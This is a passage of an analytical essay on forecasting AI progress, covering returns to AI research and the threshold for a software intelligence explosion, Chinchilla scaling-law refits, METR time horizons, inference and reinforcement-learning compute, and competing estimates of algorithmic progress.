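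Sahal's result applies here too, so 1.07 by itself is no evidence that research made AI more efficient. The evidence that it did comes mainly from particular gains that people can trace to specific research, such as those from quantisation and the compressed cache.

Two further problems push the estimate of r in opposite directions. Staff numbers rose much faster after ChatGPT appeared, and cumulative research grows more slowly than staff when hiring speeds up. If research staff had grown 35% a year before late 2022 and then 0.86 a year in the logarithm, cumulative research would have grown only about 0.55 a year on the same scale over the next three years, and r would be 1.7. The second problem is that AI now does some of the research. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, reports that OpenAI's researchers use around $600 of tokens a day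 each, or about $150,000 over a working year. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research over the period measured. If it supplied more, research input grew faster than staff numbers, and the true r is lower.

### Earlier estimates

Tadepalli compares the result with four earlier studies of the same ratio. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gave a range without a central figure. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used data on computer vision. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used computer chess, and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) looked at both language models and vision. The table adds the equivalent learning rates.

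| Study | Field | Returns r | Range | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 44% |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 52% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 56% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 58% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 73% |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 | 50–94% |

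All of these central estimates are higher than the learning rates for aircraft, ships or solar panels. This is partly because of what the curves count as experience. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year while tokens grew 4.6-fold or more, and the same improvement always gives a higher learning rate when the measure of experience grows more slowly. Only the estimates for language models and vision are based on tasks close to today's AI. The chess estimate has the narrowest range, but I would give it less weight because it concerns programs that search through moves.

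### Why one is the dividing line

Whether r is 0.9 or 1.1 makes little difference to a forecast of next year's compute per task. The difference starts to matter when AI does the research, because the improvement then speeds up further research.

In the extreme case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and ignoring duplication, the amount of research per month is proportional to efficiency. Doubling the research total multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the AI now works 2^r times as fast, so it takes 2/2^r times as long. Successive doublings therefore get quicker when r is above 1 and slower when r is below 1. When r is exactly 1, which is a learning rate of 50%, they all take the same time.

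The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns r | Efficiency gain per doubling | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.4-fold | 18 months | 55 months |
| 0.83 | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 19 months |
| 1.07 | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 10 months |
| 1.89 | 3.7-fold | 6 months | 1 month |
| 2.52 | 5.7-fold | 4 months | 5 days |

Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as progress that speeds up with no new chips and no new people. The central estimate technically produces one, but very slowly. Each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last, which over five doublings would be indistinguishable from steady progress. The upper end of the interval gives an explosion in under two years, while at the lower end research slows almost to a stop.

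With returns below 1, AI researchers alone cannot keep up the pace of improvement on fixed hardware, but AI can still improve. Historically the inputs have grown too, and with staff growing 2.4-fold a year, efficiency keeps rising steadily at any positive r.

Full automation is also an assumption. In Tadepalli's model, people still do some of the tasks, and those tasks slow down everything else, so AI must also take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the returns for this second condition at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulated cases, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the cases, and how fast it improves accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

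The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, additional AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips, and returns above 1 would not be enough for an explosion.

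## Forecasting capability from training compute

A forecaster can predict capability from training compute by projecting spending on the largest training runs, dividing it by the price of compute, using a scaling law to get a prediction error, and translating that error into ability. The steps up to the prediction error rest on fairly steady trends. There is no accepted formula for translating error into ability, so many forecasters skip that step and fit test scores directly to compute or to the date.

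### From spending to compute

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the 5-fold yearly growth it reports since 2020. With the 1.3-fold hardware figure that Tadepalli uses, the product is 4.6-fold.

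Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the trend to 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. The clusters to train them would cost around $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP, and need gigawatts of power. Epoch AI looked at investment, data, chips and energy and found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before then. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most likely causes of a slowdown.

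Training compute cannot keep growing at this rate much beyond 2030, according to the report's figures. Epoch AI expected the computing power of all installed AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, and a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of it. If training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year, a run 1,000 times larger than one in 2025 would need 40% to 70% of installed capacity, assuming it lasted as long. A longer run would need a somewhat smaller share.

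### From compute to error

The error in a scaling law, written L, is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have an error of 0.69.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, also gave a simple way to count compute. Running a model with N parameters on one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Training on D tokens therefore takes

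C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. They found that, with compute well divided between model size and text, the error falls as

L = (k/C)^0.050

where k is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%. This law has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

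L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that a perfect model would still make. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's group planned every run for the same length and estimated the results of shorter runs from errors partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla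 did better on nearly every test.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) gave the right advice but published the wrong constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours on a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
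| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting program stopped before it found the best values because Hoffmann's group averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the last term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. One clue to the problem was the narrow confidence interval, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, and the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a separate check using 115 points read from a different chart, which plots error against model size. The check gave an interval more than forty times wider than the published one and again supported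 scaling model size and training text equally.

When compute is divided optimally between model size and training data, both extra terms in the formula shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.178) with the corrected constants. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error above the floor by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66. The table starts from Chinchilla's compute, about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Error above the floor | Total error |
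|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 238 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 774 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the error above the floor but only 2.7% of the total error. The 2022 constants give a lower floor, so the error that scaling can still remove at Chinchilla's compute is 43% larger. The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

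The table also assumes that developers choose the model size and amount of text that give the lowest error for their training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that many developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. With the corrected constants, a model half the size of the one in the first row reaches the same error if it trains on 2.5 times the text. This takes 26% more training compute but roughly halves the compute needed to generate each token. A forecaster who relies on the table's assumption will therefore predict a slightly lower error than these developers achieve.

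### From error to ability

A total error of 1.974 means that the model gives the right next token a probability of 13.9% on average (geometric mean). A thousand times the compute raises that to 15.5%. The formula does not show whether the better model can fix a software bug that the other cannot.

Gopher and Chinchilla allow a rough comparison of error and ability. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla an error only 0.026 lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The small drop in error came with a large gain in ability, though Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

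A smooth error curve can also hide abrupt learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the error on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs. The error on a typical token stayed high, dropped quickly at some point in training, and then levelled off. This drop happened early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, so the combined error followed the familiar smooth power law. Novikov's model, in which a learner masters each situation the first time it comes up, produces a smooth curve in much the same way.

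The total loss therefore shows how much a model will learn from more compute, but not what it will learn. In repeated runs, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same point, so the order of learning is not random. A forecaster could use that order for tokens that some model has already learned, but it doesn't show when models will learn the rest. A token is also much smaller than a skill, and steady improvement on the steps of a job can look like the sudden arrival of a skill. If a job takes 20 steps and the model must get all of them right, raising its success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole job from 12% to 36%.

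One way forecasters have handled this gap is to forecast only tasks on which models have already begun to improve. Epoch AI did this in *AI in 2030* because performance on such tasks tends to keep rising predictably with scale. This leaves out any task on which models still score zero, and Epoch AI accepted that the method could not date the arrival of AI that matches skilled people at every cognitive task.

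The other way is to assume a link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, converts investment into effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), then uses a rule for the share of work tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. Users can change the rule and see how the simulated economy responds. Running the model does not test whether the rule is right, and its developers acknowledge that real tasks are more varied and that new tasks may appear.

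### Fitting ability directly

A simpler approach leaves out the error and fits a measure of ability directly against compute or date. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

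The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take a person, and the model usually works several times faster. A model also does not have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

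The growth rate depends on where the fit starts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024, or 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a 10-fold increase a year.

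A forecaster could relate this growth to training compute. If the horizon grows 10-fold a year while compute grows 5-fold, the horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power 1.43. But by Sahal's result, a fit against the date would describe the past equally well. The exponent also includes gains that came from better algorithms and longer reasoning.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current growth rate, that would shift the date of reaching any given horizon by a little over four months.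 ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time.

Equal ratios of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are 10-fold increases. A model generation that improved across the easier range would have made the trend look faster than the underlying progress.

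METR's tasks also favour work that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a one-week time horizon on checkable software tasks is a poor guide to when AI will be able to choose a research direction.

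Date-based fits can also badly underestimate progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it answers without writing out its reasoning. The same team's earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the horizon for models answering this way would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

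A change in how developers build models can also break a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of ability, including METR's horizons and Epoch AI's own index of benchmark scores, and scores their predictions for later models. On three of the measures, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and older ones, with a jump between them and progress two to three times faster afterwards. The fourth measure showed no speed-up, but it allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained them for. A forecaster who extended the trend in mid-2024 could not have seen the jump in the data.

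### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reasoning models depend on two uses of compute that the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 leave out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. At inference, the model can generate more tokens for intermediate steps before it answers, or try again after a failure. Reinforcement learning is a one-time cost for the developer, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of each use.

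The philosopher Toby Ord argues that further progress through reinforcement learning will be expensive. He used a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain is about half the first, Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He adds that reinforcement learning mainly helps models make use of longer outputs, so users must pay for more inference to get the benefit.

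Epoch AI disputed both parts of the argument in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It called the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. The 10,000 figure is also sensitive to rounding, since taking the four scores at face value gives about 4,300. Epoch AI also pointed to a newer training method that had more than twice the slope of an older one, though in much smaller experiments.

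The total compute needed for 10,000 times more reinforcement learning depends on its share of training compute today. If it takes 1% of the compute in a training run, the whole run would have to grow about 100-fold, which would take just under three years at 5-fold growth a year. If it already takes half, the run would have to grow 5,000-fold, which would take more than five years. Epoch AI believes the share was small when OpenAI built o1 and o3, so the early gains required little increase in total compute, which will not be possible for later ones.

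Epoch AI replied that the inference cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly, very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took o4-mini about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Part of the fall comes from the kind of small, heavily trained models that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes. Roodman's later estimate for Epoch AI, a 13-fold fall each year, supports this reply.

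Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. Even when prices fall fast, somebody has to pay the high initial price when a model first shows an ability. A forecaster should therefore include Ord's inference costs when predicting when an ability will first appear, but give more weight to Epoch AI's falling prices when predicting when it will be in wide use.

The return on extra inference also varies more between tasks than one chart can show. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The study gave the models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain on five of the benchmarks, and its last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

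| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
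| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The o1 chart implies about 30 points per tenfold increase, well above any of these. The figures are rough because the FrontierMath result rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models, and the TerminalBench conversion extrapolates from a 1.4-fold increase to a tenfold one.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A trend fitted to scores at a fixed small budget will therefore understate progress by a growing amount. Scores at large budgets, however, can overstate what models can do in practice. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but 9 points when they were not, and users with a new question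 can rarely provide that feedback.

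## Measuring algorithmic progress

A scaling law reflects the methods developers were using when researchers fitted it. Methods improve, so a training run of a given size produces a better model each year, and a forecast based on compute alone underestimates the model's capability. Forecasters correct for this with effective compute, the amount of compute needed to produce an equally good model with the methods of a chosen base year. If a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027, with methods three times as efficient as those of 2026, the effective compute is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 terms. The forecaster puts that figure into a scaling law fitted in 2026.

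The correction for better methods compounds quickly. If physical compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows about 3,400-fold in three years. If methods improve 10-fold a year, it grows 125,000-fold. Published estimates of the yearly improvement range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

### Fitting error to compute and date

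The usual method is to collect many models, fit a scaling law with an added term for the date, and read the yearly saving from that term. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their prediction errors on three standard collections of English text. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective versions that grow over time:

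N_eff = N·e^(g·t)

D_eff = D·e^(h·t)

t is the number of years since the base date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which developers get more out of each parameter and each token. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is physical compute multiplied by e^((g+h)·t). The physical compute needed to reach a fixed error therefore halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

The central estimate was the 8.4-month halving time that Tadepalli uses, equivalent to a 2.7-fold saving in compute a year. The 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months. Most of the saving came from getting more out of each token, but the fit could not distinguish better text from better training methods.

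"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, the paper puts the total reduction at about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The total is much less certain than the yearly rate. Over nine years, a constant halving time of 8.4 months gives a 7,400-fold reduction, and the ends of the interval give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. No comparison in the paper's data showed a reduction as large as 10,000-fold. The paper attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in prediction to larger models and more text, and the rest to better methods.

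The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and its data end before developers relied heavily on either.

### A common scale across benchmarks

Including the later stages requires a measure of ability that spans many years. Few benchmarks do, because weak models score zero and strong ones soon reach the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joins 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. As in Zhu's method, each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method but numbers its scale differently.

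GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the original scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available model's score rose by about 0.55 a year. But an overall score leaves out differences between skills. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on one that uses images.

To separate methods from compute, Ho and colleagues assumed that

C = k·ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at several sizes, so that only compute differed. They then calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the yearly saving in compute is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold.

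Only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data, and each had four models. The result depends heavily on which models the researcher uses to estimate k.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6-fold |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7-fold |

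If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement, so a low k gives a high rate of progress. The last row almost certainly underestimates progress, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. Across the three families, the intervals range from no progress to 50-fold a year.

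The central estimate passes one rough check. If the frontier rises 0.55 a year and methods contribute 0.30, compute contributes about 0.25. With k at 0.168, that implies training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the 5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports from separate data.

A single yearly rate may also hide a change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In the original units, growth went from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. If compute contributed 0.25 a year throughout, the saving from better methods rose from about 1.8-fold to about 13-fold a year. This inference is fragile because the same test for a break found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

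### Catching up and moving the frontier

Estimates are much higher when they measure how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published one such estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on an index of benchmark scores, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction in compute across levels is 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgment, is nearly 60-fold.

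Critics objected that a few inefficient models drove these results. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used a great deal of compute to reach their scores, so any efficient model that followed made progress look rapid. However, removing both lowers the weighted average only to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. The estimates are still very sensitive to the performance level chosen. One level gives a saving of about 30,000-fold a year, and a slightly higher one gives 2-fold. Ho and colleagues tried the same approach in an appendix to their 2025 paper and got between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. As a warning, they noted that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would be a saving of more than 200 million-fold if extended over a year.

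Even if measured perfectly, the rate at which followers catch up would be higher than the rate of progress at the frontier. Followers can train on text generated by the leading model, a technique called distillation, and they know in advance that the target can be reached.

Algorithmic progress can look much faster when measured by catching up to an existing model than when measured at the frontier. In a hypothetical example, the leading developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 to train a model that scores 60 on a benchmark. In 2027 a rival reaches 60 with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less compute, partly by training on the leader's output. The same year, the leader uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a better model, which would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2026 methods, so progress at the frontier is 3-fold. A forecaster who applied the 20-fold rate to the leader's new run would estimate its effective compute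 at 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly seven times too high.

The 20-fold rate is the right one for forecasting when smaller companies, or governments with modest budgets, will be able to train a model as good as today's best. It is also MIRI's forecast for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Higher running costs can offset part of such a saving. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its older Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold saving per year. But the newer model costs more to run because it generates many more tokens before it answers.

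### Gains that appear only at scale

None of these estimates identifies which inventions produced the savings. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without each of the main improvements since 2012 to measure how much compute each one saved. Together the improvements reduced compute 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for techniques they did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

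They argue that most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. The biggest change was the switch around 2017 from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated both networks' curves of error against compute to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023.

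| Change | Saving at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Rebalancing model size and text, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements, which save the same at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

Measured in logarithms, 88% of the total comes from the two changes that matter more as compute grows.

A little algebra shows why this undermines a yearly rate. Suppose the error above the floor falls as C^(−p) for LSTMs and as C^(−q) for transformers, where q is larger than p. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C is then proportional to C^(q/p), so the transformer's saving is proportional to C^(q/p − 1). This saving grows with compute even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues find that the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows about 63% a year while compute grows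 4.1-fold a year, so q/p − 1 is about 0.35. When the baseline is a plain transformer instead of an LSTM, the same series of models has a constant 2-fold advantage, so its measured rate of progress is zero.

Multiplying compute growth by a historical rate of algorithmic progress can give an accurate forecast as long as compute keeps growing as it did. That accuracy doesn't show that algorithmic progress would continue without that growth.

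The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformers had about 29 million parameters. A well-tuned LSTM might also scale better than the ones tested. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the gap between the two exponents was widened or narrowed by 25%. The result differs greatly from that of Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 estimated the transformer's saving at about 7-fold, with an interval from 3-fold to 46-fold. Their formula allowed transformers only a constant percentage cut in error, so the part of the saving that grows with scale was probably attributed to the date term.

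Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how a company could remove the effect of scale from its measurements of algorithmic progress. The company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured saving is 3.3-fold. The company also trains a small model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the small model, the saving at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

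On a log scale, the corrected figure is about three quarters of the original, which would lower Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to research from 1.07 to about 0.81. Davidson expects the real correction to be small because he guesses that companies compare methods every few months, too often for compute to grow much in between. Outsiders cannot check this without the companies' data.

### Compute, researchers and time

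Sahal's result for experience curves also applies to algorithmic progress. Each year, training compute grows about 5-fold, research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold, and the compute needed to reach a fixed error falls about 2.7-fold. A forecaster can model this reduction in compute as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.6, as a power of research staff with an exponent of about 1.15, or as a constant yearly rate. If all three rates are steady, the three models fit past data equally well.

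The closest AI equivalent to the wartime orders that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied is an experiment that holds compute fixed and changes only the method, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Such experiments are cheap only at small scale, where better methods save the least compute.

Another check is to compare the cost of the same task in different years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, reports that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat, a small open-source model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, now costs $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for 6-fold, better learning algorithms for 5-fold, better use of the chips for 2.5-fold and better training text for 8-fold. On that split, everything except hardware improved 1.9-fold a year, or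 1.4-fold if better text is left out. The essay puts progress in core learning algorithms since 2018 at roughly 30% a year, the lowest of the estimates. All these figures are for a very small model, for which Gundlach's results would also predict slow progress.

The essay also describes how a forecaster can count the same gain twice. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical output from its chips, buys many more, and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the company's usable compute has grown only in proportion to its chips. A forecaster who multiplies the growth in chips by that 1.5 will overestimate progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. According to the essay, his figure probably includes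 such gains, some of them from new hardware.

### Evidence from inside the labs

Outside researchers have to guess how much compute the leading companies use, but in late 2026 the companies began to publish some of their own figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan says that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

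If so, estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on public compute figures are too low. Suppose a researcher's compute figure for the latest model is three times too high, and the figure for a model two years older is right. Compute then grew more slowly than the researcher estimated, by a factor of √3 a year, and better methods must account for the difference. An estimated 6-fold yearly saving in compute would become about 10-fold.

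Kaplan's account differs from the finding that compute supplied most of the improvement up to 2023, but the two cover different periods and use different measures. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study looked only at text prediction. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new methods. A developer can therefore depend on a growing stock of chips even if its final training runs stay small.

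In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. If compute supplied half of the earlier improvement and still contributes the same amount, the contribution of better methods has tripled. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the estimate.

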